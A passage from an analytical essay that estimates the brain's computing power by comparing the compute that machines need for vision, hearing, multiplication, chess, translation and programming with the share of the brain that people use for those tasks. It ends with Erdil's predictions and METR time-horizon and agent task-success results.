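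He thought his estimate could be too high or too low. Vision is very important and the retina has to be thin enough for light to pass through, so it may have evolved to pack more computing into each cubic millimetre than average brain tissue does, which would make the estimate too high. If the retina computes ten times as densely as the rest of the brain, for example, the estimate should be about 1e13 rather than 1e14. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so better designs may have evolved there, and in that case the estimate is too low.

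If the retina is unusually dense, the efficiency rule has a problem. It favors the retina because selection has had so long to perfect it, but multiplying by 100,000 assumes that selection did equally well everywhere else. Strengthening the case for choosing the retina therefore weakens the case for scaling up from it. The result would err on the high side, so it could still be useful as an amount of compute that is probably enough, but it would be a poor best guess.

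Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made an adjustment of this kind in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He presumes that a typical piece of the brain is less active than a retina in use, and thinks a reasonable correction would bring the estimate below 1e13 FLOP/s. Other differences could raise the estimate, since the retina has fewer connections and feedback loops than the cortex and probably changes less with learning. Still, some retina experts who spoke to Carlsmith were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

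### Neural networks that imitate the retina

The highest estimates come from a newer approach, in which researchers train a neural network to predict the spikes that ganglion cells produce when the eye sees a natural scene, rather than write a program to find edges. Carlsmith estimated how much compute two of these networks would need to model a whole human retina.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a network on salamander retinal cells in 2019. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7, close to the limit of about 0.8 set by the cells' own reliability. The network needs about 2e10 FLOP to predict one second of activity in a single cell. Predicting 2,500 cells would take only slightly more, about 2.2e10, because only the last layer has to grow. The compute per cell therefore depends on how many cells share the network. Carlsmith assumed 2,500, which gives about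 1e7 FLOP/s per cell and 1e13 FLOP/s for a million cells. If he had assumed around ten, as in a typical experiment, his estimate for the retina would have been about 2e15 FLOP/s.

The other network, which Batty and colleagues trained on primate cells in 2017, uses about 1e5 FLOP for each 0.83 milliseconds of activity, or roughly 1e8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith wasn't sure how the compute would scale and assumed one copy of the network per cell, which gives 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina. Applying the same scaling factors as before to both networks gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

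These estimates for the retina are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. The functions he left out may account for some of the gap, but the networks also have to reproduce what particular cells do in order to predict their spikes, whereas a program that finds edges can use any method that works. Moravec makes this point in *Ripples and Puddles*. For his estimate, he assumes that a few hundred thousand calculations a second can do the work of a few hundred neurons. He expects that representing each neuron separately would take more computation, "maybe a lot", because it rules out more efficient ways of doing the whole task.

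The retina networks also seem bigger than they need to be. EfficientNet-B2, a program that recognises objects in photographs, can label ten colour pictures a second with about 1e10 FLOP/s. The salamander network uses about twice that to predict the output of a small patch of retina from a black-and-white image 50 pixels square. A program that recognises objects has to find edges, so it must do some of what the retina does, along with a good deal that the retina doesn't. Carlsmith treats the retina networks as weak evidence for a figure above his main range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. They deserve even less weight in a forecast of what AI can do, because an AI system has to see well but doesn't have to reproduce the output of ganglion cells.

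### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

Recognising objects is closer than edge detection to what people mean by seeing. Most of it happens in the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. Image classifiers seem to do something similar, and both they and the visual cortex contain units that respond to edges and curves. Networks trained only to sort pictures into categories can also predict about half of the explainable variation in how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to images.

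Carlsmith based his estimate on EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition program. Its five guesses about a picture include the right answer 95% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 categories. At least one person scored 94.9% on the same test. The program needs 1e9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes about 1e10 FLOP/s.

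This number is not far from one Moravec projected two decades earlier in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* Programs in the 1990s took about an hour to find three-dimensional objects in clutter on a computer running 10 million instructions a second, so he expected the task to need about 1e10 instructions a second. The two tasks are not identical, but it is mildly reassuring that the estimates of the compute a machine needs are similar.

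To get from 1e10 to a figure for the brain, Carlsmith also had to guess how much extra compute a program would need to match a person in every way that matters, and how much of the visual cortex does work comparable to the program's.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra compute for full human level | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Running compute, in FLOP/s | 1e11 | 1e12 | 1e13 |
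| Tissue doing comparable work | 10% of visual cortex | 1% of visual cortex | 1% of V1 |
| Share of the brain's neurons | 0.1% to 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.03% |
| Implied whole-brain compute, in FLOP/s | 1e13 to 1e14 | 1e15 to 1e16 | 3e16 to 3e17 |

V1 is the area of the visual cortex that handles the early stages of seeing. The factor of ten allows for the finer detail that the eye supplies, since the optic nerve has about a million fibres, compared with 150,000 input values for a typical classifier. The factor of 100 is roughly the extra compute needed to run a larger network that copes better with unfamiliar everyday photographs. Carlsmith says he pulled the factor of 1,000 "out of thin air".

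The estimate also depends on the task. EfficientDet-D7, a program that locates several objects in one picture, uses 300 times as many FLOP per picture as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith notes that using it would raise the estimate by a few orders of magnitude, though one would then have to define human-level performance on that task.

He considers all these estimates very tentative. A total well above 1e17 requires assuming that EfficientNet-B2 has only about a thousandth of the compute needed to do what 1% of V1 does. That seems like a lot to assume, so he takes the estimates only as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low.

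Drexler made a similar calculation with an older classifier, which also needs about 1e10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. He assumed that it does the work of about 1% of the visual cortex, the same percentage as in Carlsmith's middle case, but got 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole brain instead of 1e15 to 1e16. Most of the difference comes from Carlsmith's hundredfold allowance for better performance, which Drexler didn't make. The rest comes from their estimates of the visual cortex's size, which Drexler puts at more than 10% of the brain and Carlsmith at 1% to 10% of its neurons.

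### Estimates from hearing

Drexler also used Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech recogniser, which could match or beat people at transcribing some spoken English and Mandarin. It needs about 1e9 FLOP/s to transcribe one speaker in real time. Drexler estimated that the relevant parts of the cortex make up more than 1% of the brain, and supposed that transcription at the program's level would use a tenth of them. If the task therefore uses about a thousandth of the brain, the whole brain would be equivalent to 1e12 FLOP/s, which is at the bottom of the range for perception.

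Kurzweil had earlier used a program by Lloyd Watts that works out where sounds come from. It needed about 1e11 calculations a second. Kurzweil also assumed that the task uses a thousandth of the brain, so he estimated 1e14 calculations a second for the whole brain. Locating a sound may take 100 times as much computing as transcribing speech, but it seems at least as likely that the programs differed in efficiency or in how much of the human ability they covered.

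Drexler made similar estimates for other tasks, including translation, and all of them fell between 1e12 and 1e14 FLOP/s. He concluded that a computer with 1e15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's raw capacity. He argued that anyone who disagrees would have to believe that a wide range of substantial tasks all use an implausibly small fraction of the brain.

Agreement between the estimates from different tasks is weaker evidence if they share an error. Deep Speech 2 transcribed words but couldn't follow a conversation or detect that the speaker was annoyed, and the classifier named objects but couldn't determine how to pick them up. If each program does less than the part of the brain it is compared with, every estimate is too low, and adding more tasks of the same kind won't reveal the problem. Drexler tried to avoid this by counting only the brain activity needed for the program's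 narrow task, but that share is very hard to judge.

### How much of the brain is seeing

Nobody can isolate the part of the visual cortex that classifies images, because neurons there also respond to other things. In experiments described by Carlsmith, the same neurons in a mouse's V1 respond to images and to the animal's own movement. Mouse V1 neurons also respond differently to identical scenes depending on where the animal thinks it is in a virtual maze.

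An experiment on monkeys gives a rough idea of how little of the activity may be relevant. Researchers recorded 307 neurons in V1 while showing the monkeys pictures. The picture explained more than 15% of the variation in spiking in only about half of the neurons. In those neurons it explained about 28% on average, and networks trained to recognise objects could account for about half of that. If the picture explained nothing in the other neurons, the networks account for 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5, or 7%, of the activity in V1. Carlsmith mentions the 7% as a possible minimum but doesn't rely on it. Variation in spiking isn't the same as computing capacity, and a neuron whose activity seems unrelated to the picture may still help the animal see.

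Drexler finds it hard to argue that the early visual processing that classifiers imitate takes more than 10% or less than 0.1% of the brain's activity. For a classifier that runs at 1e10 FLOP/s, those limits give 1e11 to 1e13 FLOP/s for the brain. But Carlsmith uses shares as low as 0.003%, about thirty times below Drexler's minimum.

Part of this disagreement is about how to measure the visual cortex's share of the brain. Carlsmith counted neurons, most of which are in the cerebellum, so the share might be larger if measured by volume, energy or synapses. Drexler at one point puts the visual cortex at about 20% of the brain. If 1% of that tissue does the classifier's work, the classifier matches 0.2% of the brain, and Carlsmith's middle case falls from between 1e15 and 1e16 to 5e14.

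### What counts as seeing as well as a person

The machine's side of the comparison looks more solid because anyone can count a program's FLOP, but the count is only useful if the program is as good as a person at the task. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a forum post that applies the same method, treats image recognition programs as about as good as human raters, which was a fair description of their performance on ImageNet by 2020.

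Image classifiers fell short of human vision outside ImageNet. Carlsmith describes classifiers whose performance fell by 40 to 45% on a set of everyday photographs chosen to avoid the usual biases, although a later network recovered much of the loss. Small changes to a picture could make a classifier mistake a school bus for an ostrich. People also recognise far more than ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They know about 5,000 faces on average and can pick out one particular mug. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks the same pictures, giving the people only a fifth of a second to look. The networks did better on ordinary pictures, but people generally did better on altered ones.

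Geirhos and other researchers later assembled a standard test of this, with 17 sets of altered pictures and results from people tested on the same pictures in a laboratory. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares 31 models with people on 14 of the sets, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses the full suite. Researchers use the test partly to see whether machines make the same mistakes as people. Carlsmith points out that this doesn't matter for estimating compute, because a machine can be as good as a person while getting different pictures wrong.

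A more serious problem is that the alterations are no longer new to the models. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows that the huge collections of web images used to train recent models contain plenty of noise and blur, so a model may do well on blurred pictures because it was trained on them. The paper therefore introduces six stranger distortions. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other small pictures with matching colours, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines.

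Nineteen students then sorted the distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, chair and boat, with a cash bonus for doing well. Their answers over 11,400 trials set a human standard for 58 vision models. The best models matched or beat the best people, so the advantage people had on altered pictures in 2018 had gone, at least on this test. The pictures were still hard for many models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose systems from 2024.

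### The visual-cortex estimate with a newer model

This result can replace one of Carlsmith's guesses. A forecaster can start with the compute used by the kind of model that now does as well as people on strange pictures, instead of multiplying an old classifier's compute by 10, 100 or 1,000.

Many of the models that Li and colleagues tested are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and apply nearly all of their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to every patch. Each parameter takes about two FLOP per patch, one to multiply and one to add. A large vision transformer with a billion parameters and 1,000 patches per picture therefore needs about 2e12 FLOP per picture, or 2,000 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. This is an estimate for a large vision transformer, not a measurement of the model that scored highest.

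At ten pictures a second, the model needs 2e13 FLOP/s. But the students had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and another two seconds to answer. If the fair comparison is one picture every 2.5 seconds, the model needs 8e11 FLOP/s. The table gives the implied whole-brain compute at both speeds for shares of the brain in Carlsmith's range.

| Share of the brain | Ten pictures a second | One picture every 2.5 seconds |
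|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2e15 | 8e13 |
| 0.1% | 2e16 | 8e14 |
| 0.01% | 2e17 | 8e15 |
| 0.003% | 7e17 | 3e16 |

Carlsmith got 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for his middle case, a share of 0.01% to 0.1%. The new figure is 20 times higher at ten pictures a second and slightly lower at the students' own pace. In the second column, the much better model uses more compute, but people also need more time for difficult pictures, and the two effects almost exactly cancel. No one has shown that people could sort these pictures at ten a second, though that is a reasonable speed for recognising ordinary objects at a glance.

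The new estimates may be too high. EfficientNet-B2's designers tried to keep its FLOP down, but a billion-parameter transformer may be much larger than the task requires, particularly when there are only 16 possible answers. If a model a tenth of the size could match the students, every number in the table would fall by a factor of ten.

These estimates could also be too low. Brains did not evolve to recognise objects through a mosaic of photographs, so there is less reason to expect them to be efficient at it than at seeing ordinary scenes. Li and colleagues included images that are hard for people, and set the highest difficulty level so that either people or a standard vision model would have to guess. Matching people on these images doesn't show that a model can judge distances or predict where a ball will land.

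Speech estimates would shift in the same way. A newer recogniser that applied a billion parameters to 50 slices of sound a second would need 1e11 FLOP/s, a hundred times as much as Deep Speech 2. If the task takes a thousandth of the brain, as Drexler assumes, the estimate for the whole brain would rise from 1e12 to 1e14 FLOP/s. The higher estimate is better only if the newer program recognises speech better and isn't simply bigger.

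### Whether perception gives a stable figure

Using perception tasks, as the efficiency rule recommends, does not narrow the estimates to within a factor of a thousand. Leaving out the networks that imitate retinal cells removes the highest numbers, but the remaining estimates still run from 1e12 to nearly 1e18 FLOP/s. The rule also leaves most of the important decisions open. In the new vision estimate, the share of the brain alone changes the answer by a factor of about 300, and the speed of the comparison changes it by another factor of 25.

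Newer AI models make it easier to say that a machine has reached human level on a given test, but they don't show which part of the brain does the same work. Forecasters would need a better account of what the visual cortex does to identify that part, and Meister's view of the brain suggests that there may be no clear answer.

Most of the estimates based on perceptual tasks fall between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s, the range that Carlsmith got by counting synapses. This agreement is only a mild reason to doubt that his estimate is wrong by many orders of magnitude, because several of the perceptual estimates rest on guesses that could easily have been ten times larger or smaller.

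For the maximum rule, which ignores brain shares, perception has so far required between 1e9 FLOP/s for Deep Speech 2 and about 2e13 FLOP/s for a large vision transformer processing ten images a second. These numbers are far more reliable in one respect, because anyone can check them. But they measure what today's programs need to pass particular tests, and a robot that could see well enough to clean a stranger's kitchen might need much more.

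## Estimates from arithmetic, chess and language

Long multiplication, chess and office work are far too recent for natural selection to have shaped the brain for them. If Moravec and Erdil are right, the brain should do these tasks inefficiently, and the formula that gave 1e12 to nearly 1e18 FLOP/s for seeing and hearing should give lower figures for them. It gives much lower figures for arithmetic and modern chess programs, but its figures for language are about as high as many of those for perception. The language figures depend on guesses about the size of current AI models and how much text they process.

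### Multiplication

Carlsmith points out that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes a great many spikes and a lot of energy, while a computer does it with one FLOP. Numbers of that size can have ten digits. Suppose that someone with an exceptional memory takes 100 seconds and uses a tenth of the brain. A machine that keeps pace needs one FLOP every 100 seconds, so the implied whole-brain compute is:

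0.01 FLOP/s ÷ 0.1 = 0.1 FLOP/s

This is 16 orders of magnitude below 1e15 FLOP/s, and changing the assumptions hardly narrows the gap. If the person took 1,000 seconds and used only a thousandth of the brain, the estimate would still be 1 FLOP/s.

A chip has to do many smaller things to perform one FLOP, so we can also compare spikes with transistors. Carlsmith cites a design for a 32-bit multiplier with more than 20,000 transistors. If about 1e14 spikes arrive at the brain's synapses each second, a tenth of the brain receives 1e15 of them in 100 seconds. By this comparison, the brain still uses about 50 billion times as many basic events as the chip to multiply two numbers.

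Moravec estimated that people do general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS (a million instructions per second), or less than one instruction a second. In the same essay, he estimated the whole brain at 100 million MIPS. The two figures are compatible because special-purpose hardware can be very weak at other tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chips that processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer with 3 million MIPS could, but it had only about 1,000 MIPS for any other job. Estimating its chess hardware from its speed at other jobs would have given a figure 3,000 times too low. Estimating the brain's compute from how fast people multiply would give a figure that is too low for the same reason, and by a much larger factor.

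### What the multiplication figure can be used for

Carlsmith rejects arithmetic and board games as measures of the brain's compute because the brain was not optimised for them. He doubts that the neural resources people use for tic-tac-toe, checkers, chess and Go bear any simple relation to the FLOP/s that machines have needed to match human play. This is a good reason given his question, because a task that a pocket calculator can do provides almost no evidence about how much compute would be enough for any task a brain can do.

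A forecaster may want to know when machines will take over a particular kind of work, and arithmetic was once paid work. In 1940, someone forecasting when machines would replace clerks who multiplied numbers all day needed to know how much compute the multiplication took, which was about 0.01 FLOP/s per clerk. A forecast based on the 1e15 FLOP/s of a clerk's whole brain would have been decades too late.

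The running compute was the number that mattered, and it correctly described what a machine needed. Dividing it by the share of the clerk's brain used for the work would only have produced an absurd estimate for the whole brain. A whole-brain estimate becomes useful when nobody yet knows how much compute a machine needs for the work, because the brain is then the only working example.

The low figure for multiplication doesn't apply to the rest of a job, either. Accountants began using calculators for sums, but they still had to read clients' letters and decide which expenses looked suspicious. A machine that does the whole job needs enough compute for the job's most demanding part. Not all the work that matters is like multiplication, so the economic rule doesn't lead to a tiny figure.

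### Deep Blue and the 1/30 assumption

Chess looked like a better test because it requires judgement and planning as well as calculation. Moravec used it to check the figure he had derived from the retina. Deep Blue was roughly Kasparov's equal and had 3 million MIPS for chess, or 3e12 instructions per second. Moravec's estimate for the brain was 1e14, about 30 times as much. He explained the difference by supposing that Kasparov could apply his brain to the "strange problems of chess" with an efficiency of 1/30, and concluded that the match supported the estimate. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, adds that hardly anyone else could reach that efficiency.

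Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. The 1/30 figure is Deep Blue's compute divided by the estimate he wanted to test. A different assumed efficiency would have supported a different estimate equally well.

| Assumed efficiency | Implied whole-brain compute, in instructions per second |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 9e12 |
| 1/30 | 9e13 |
| 1/300 | 9e14 |
| 1/3,000 | 9e15 |

Had the retina given him 1e16, Moravec would have needed an efficiency of about 1/3,300, and nothing known about Kasparov rules that out.

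The "efficiency" also combines three factors. Deep Blue's compute divided by the brain's capacity equals s × k ÷ b, where s is the share of his brain that Kasparov used for chess, and k and b are again the waste in the program and in the brain. If he used a tenth of his brain and the program was perfectly efficient, his brain was only about three times as wasteful as the program. If the program was very wasteful, his brain must have been much more so. In 1998 nobody could tell how wasteful Deep Blue was, but newer chess programs give some idea.

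### What chess engines need now

Programmers compare chess programs, or engines, by Elo rating, a score based on results against other rated players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the available points. Kasparov's rating at the time of the match was about 2850.

The 2020 forum post *measuring hardware overhang* reports thousands of games between copies of Stockfish 8, a strong chess engine released in 2016. The copies could examine different numbers of positions, and the post calculates how fast a computer each would need. Stockfish 8 reached an Elo rating of 2850 at 68 MIPS, less than a 1994 desktop computer could do. Deep Blue had 44,000 times as much compute.

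A 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used speeds that other people had published for Stockfish on old computers instead of inferring them from MIPS, which moved the date from 1994 to 1997. The new results allow a rough check on the 68 MIPS figure. Stockfish was rated 2802 when it examined 68,300 positions per move and 2977 at 136,500, so it would have reached 2850 at about 83,000. A slightly later version used about 50,000 instructions per position on a 1990s Pentium, which makes about 4e9 instructions per move. That is about 180 MIPS at the 22.5 seconds per move used to calibrate the ratings, or 23 MIPS at three minutes per move, a typical pace for championship chess. The original figure lies between these two, and even 180 MIPS is less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's compute.

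If Stockfish could match Kasparov with 68 MIPS, Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain implies that Kasparov's efficiency was about 1/1.5 million. The estimate could still be right, but chess never supported it, because it fits an efficiency of 1/30 as well as one 50,000 times lower.

This comparison is imperfect because Kasparov earned his rating against people and Stockfish earned its rating against other programs, and ratings are only meaningful within the group of players that produced them. For example, a chess program that uses a neural network with 270 million parameters has a rating of about 2300 against other programs but reached 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess. Stockfish might therefore need a rating well above 2850 on its own scale to equal Kasparov. Even if it needed 3302, about 450 points more, this would take 39,000 MIPS, less than a seventieth of Deep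 Blue's compute. That estimate multiplies the roughly 777,000 positions a second at which Stockfish reached 3302 on a single desktop processor by the Pentium's 50,000 instructions per position.

Newer versions of Stockfish may need less compute. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that the latest version had a rating of 3652 by April 2026. According to SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, a description of a processor benchmark, it evaluates close positions with a small neural network that updates incrementally after each move. Most of its arithmetic uses low-precision whole numbers, so counting only floating-point operations would miss nearly all of the work. Instructions per second are a fairer measure for chess engines, though only roughly comparable to FLOP/s.

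### Which player counts as human level

In the 2021 results, extra compute helps a weak engine far more than a strong one, which is another problem with using chess to estimate the brain's compute. Cutting Stockfish from 17.5 million positions per move to 8.7 million lowered its rating by only 14 points, while cutting it from 8,500 to 4,300 lowered its rating by 335 points to 1903, about the level of a good club player.

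Matching Kasparov therefore took Stockfish about 20 times as much compute as matching the club player, though the two players' brains are roughly the same size. A forecaster who used the club player as the benchmark would get a whole-brain estimate 20 times lower than one who used Kasparov, and neither choice is more correct. This problem is much smaller for vision estimates, because everyone with normal eyesight recognises a chair about equally well.

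For a forecast of paid work, an ordinary competent worker is usually a better comparison than the best player, because most jobs don't require the best person in the world. If the aim is to measure the brain, Moravec could reasonably reply that the highest figure is the most informative, because the best player comes closest to showing what a brain can do.

### Chess networks that don't search

Stockfish finds its moves by examining tens of thousands of positions, which no person does. Some neural networks instead choose a move from a single evaluation of the board, much as a strong player does in a fast game. These networks need more compute than Stockfish but far less than Deep Blue.

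Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained a network with 243 million parameters that uses 12.8 billion operations per move. It slightly outperformed the 270-million-parameter network mentioned above, which evaluates the position after every legal move and uses 427 billion. Their count is roughly one operation per parameter for each of the board's 64 squares, so counting multiplications and additions separately would about double it. With that doubling, the 243-million-parameter network uses about 5e9 FLOP/s at five seconds per move.

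It isn't clear how strong this makes the network in human terms. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a closely related network, with the same number of layers and the same width, as playing at grandmaster level without search. In the only match against a person that the paper reports, that network won all five games, but its opponent was rated just above 2100, well below grandmaster level. Search still helps a great deal. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), an older network from the Leela Chess Zero project scored 2292 when it played its top-ranked move without searching and 2858 when it first explored 400 possible continuations.

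The compute a machine needs for the same task can also change quickly. The 427-billion-operation network appeared in February 2024, and by September Monroe and Chalmers had matched it with about a thirtieth of the compute, largely by giving the network a better way to represent how squares relate to each other. A forecaster who estimated the brain's capacity from the first network and then switched to the second would have lowered the estimate thirtyfold in seven months, even though the brain had not changed.

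### Whether other expert work is like chess

A reader of the 2020 post suggests extending the chess result to other skilled work. AI design, programming and aircraft engineering seem about as far from what the brain evolved to do as chess is. If experts' brains are about equally efficient at all these tasks, then matching the best engineers should take about as much compute as matching the best chess players. Taken literally, with Stockfish's 68 MIPS as the chess figure, this argument implies that a cheap computer from the 1990s could do an engineer's job with the right software.

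The same reader's example of arithmetic shows the flaw in the argument. Like chess, multiplication is remote from anything the brain evolved to do, but it requires billions of times less compute. If the brain's capacity is 1e15 FLOP/s and each skill uses a tenth of it, the brain uses about 1e16 times more compute than multiplication requires and at least a million times more than chess requires. The brain's inefficiency can therefore differ by ten orders of magnitude between skills that are equally new to evolution, so there is no reason to expect its inefficiency at engineering to match that at chess in particular.

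Chess may also be unusually easy to play with little compute. Its rules fit on a page, and a program always has complete information about where the pieces are and what each move will do. An engineer has to know how metal fatigues, what a client meant by an ambiguous sentence and which supplier tends to deliver late. A program that does this work has to store and use a great deal of knowledge, so its minimum compute is probably much higher.

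General-purpose systems also need more compute than specialised ones. Moravec guessed that a universal machine might use ten or more times the resources of one specialised for a task. For chess, the gap seems much larger. As of April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known language model (an AI system that produces text) that had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words, although such models use thousands of times as much compute as Stockfish needs to play at Kasparov's level. If companies automate work with one general model instead of writing a separate program for each job, a forecast should use the general model's compute.

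### Translation

Drexler's translation estimate, from his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, predates today's language models. It uses Google's neural machine translation system, which had reportedly approached the quality of human translators. The system needed about 1e11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. Drexler thought it plausible that people use as much as 1% of their brain activity to translate at the system's level, which he took to involve "vocabulary, syntax, and idiom, but not broader understanding". This implies whole-brain compute of 1e11 ÷ 0.01, or 1e13 FLOP/s.

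This equals Drexler's estimate from image recognition, although language is a much newer skill than vision. That could mean the brain is no less efficient at language than at vision. But Drexler chose the 1% share by judgement, and a share of 0.1% or 10% would have given 1e14 or 1e12. Carlsmith lists the estimate but did not check it.

One sentence per second is also faster than people translate. At 20 words per sentence, that is 1,200 words a minute, whereas people speak at around 150. An interpreter keeping up with a speaker translates one such sentence every eight seconds. At that pace, the program needs only about 1.3e10 FLOP/s, and the estimate for the brain falls to 1.3e12 FLOP/s.

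### Language models at a person's pace

Current language models do much more than translate. They write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and use their parameters to choose each one. In many models, only some parameters are active for each token. Drexler describes an early version of this design, called a mixture of experts, which can make a network 100 to 1,000 times larger with little increase in compute. Compute therefore depends on the number of active parameters, each of which takes about two FLOP per token. This estimate excludes the compute used to relate each token to the text before it, which can become significant in long documents.

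The companies that build the strongest models generally don't disclose how large those models are, so this estimate assumes a model with 1e11 active parameters, which needs 2e11 FLOP per token. It uses 8e11 FLOP/s at 4 tokens per second, about the speed of a fast talker, and 2e13 FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second. If the model were ten times larger or smaller, both figures would change by the same factor.

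For work that requires thought, the total number of tokens is a better guide than the lower speed, which is how fast people produce language. A person thinks silently before answering a hard question, but a model does much of the equivalent work by writing out its reasoning, often at far greater length than the answer. To finish a difficult job as soon as a person would, the model may have to produce tokens much faster than anyone can talk.

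### An hour of professional work

Carlsmith's examples of tasks the brain can do include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. Leading models can now often do jobs of this size. Suppose the model with 1e11 active parameters processes a million tokens, including the existing code it reads, its reasoning, its failed attempts and the final program. At 2e11 FLOP per token, the total is 2e17 FLOP. Spread over the hour a person would take, this is about 6e13 FLOP/s.

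The model doesn't have to take an hour. If it finished in six minutes, it would use ten times as many FLOP/s for a tenth of the time, and the same hardware could do ten such jobs in an hour. Dividing the task's total FLOP by the person's time gives the compute needed to replace one worker, which is what matters for an economic forecast.

The million tokens are an assumption, as is the model's size. The table gives the running compute in FLOP/s for a range of both.

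| Tokens for the job | 1e10 active parameters | 1e11 active parameters | 1e12 active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6e11 | 6e12 | 6e13 |
| 1 million | 6e12 | 6e13 | 6e14 |
| 10 million | 6e13 | 6e14 | 6e15 |

The result varies by a factor of 10,000. Developers know both numbers for their own models and could greatly narrow the range by publishing them. The share of a programmer's brain that the job uses would still be a guess. If that share is between a tenth and the whole, the middle figure of 6e13 implies between 6e13 and 6e14 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

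Even accurate numbers for one model would not show how much compute the job requires. The figure could be too high, because the same model can discuss medieval law and write in dozens of languages, and most of what it stores is probably of no use for fixing a program. It may also need far more attempts than a better-designed model would. But the figure is too low if the model's code passes its tests and is still hard for anyone else to maintain, because then the model hasn't matched the programmer.

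### Comparing the estimates

The table below uses a brain fraction of a tenth for every task except translation, for which it uses Drexler's 1%. The chess figures are in instructions per second, except the neural network's, which is in FLOP/s. The last three rows use the model with 1e11 active parameters.

| Task | Running compute | Share of the brain | Implied whole-brain compute |
|---|---|---|---|
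| Multiplying two large numbers in 100 seconds | 0.01 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Chess at Kasparov's level, Stockfish 8 | 7e7 | 10% | 7e8 |
| Strong fast chess, network without search | 5e9 | 10% | 5e10 |
| Chess at Kasparov's level, Deep Blue | 3e12 | 10% | 3e13 |
| Translating one sentence per second | 1e11 | 1% | 1e13 |
| Writing at 4 tokens per second | 8e11 | 10% | 8e12 |
| Writing at 100 tokens per second | 2e13 | 10% | 2e14 |
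| Solving an hour-long software problem, 1 million tokens | 6e13 | 10% | 6e14 |

The figures for language and programming fall within the range for perception, as one would expect if a single learning system in the brain handles old and new skills about equally well. But the match could also arise because developers choose a model's size partly by what they can afford to train and run, so its compute reflects the price of chips as well as the difficulty of the work. Deep Blue's figure also looked close to a brain's in 1997, and better software later reduced the compute needed for the same standard of chess by a factor of thousands. Language work may have much less room for improvement, but nobody has shown how much.

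The economic rule uses the running compute column. If the assumptions about the software problem are about right, a forecaster can use 6e13 FLOP/s for that kind of work without knowing anything about the programmer's brain, and should expect the figure to fall as models improve. A large vision transformer processing ten images a second uses less, at 2e13 FLOP/s. On these numbers, programming, which people are paid to do, would be the most demanding task measured so far, and would set the estimate under the maximum rule instead of object recognition.

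## Which tasks deployed AI systems have mastered first

The order in which machines reached human level at different tasks is another test of the evolutionary argument. If the brain performs recently evolved skills inefficiently, a machine should need less compute to match people at them. Because compute has become cheaper every year, machines should then have reached human level at new skills sooner than at old ones.

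Erdil made predictions of this kind in December 2024, and there are now almost two years of results to compare them with. He expected AI to take over a task earlier if natural selection had done little to optimise humans for it, and if developers could train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

| Work | Prediction | Erdil's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research | Early | New skill; the best researchers are far ahead of typical ones |
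| Software engineering | Early | New skill; plenty of code to train on |
| Novels, music and digital art | Early | At most as old as language; plenty of examples |
| Parts of senior management that don't require being there in person | Early, but mostly as help for managers | Very new skill; little training data |
| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | Late | High demands on perception and dexterity |

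Erdil notes that teachers and pharmacists mostly work in person but that their jobs don't need complex perception or movement, so working in person isn't what makes a job late on this list. His condition about data doesn't depend on how efficient the brain is, so the predictions could come true even if he is wrong about evolution.

### Research and software

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on this work with time horizons. It times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives the same tasks to an AI agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long the professionals take, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks the agent can do, not how long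 the agent can run.

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted the same tasks.

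Agents do less well on the work that companies give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied widely with the kind of work: Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

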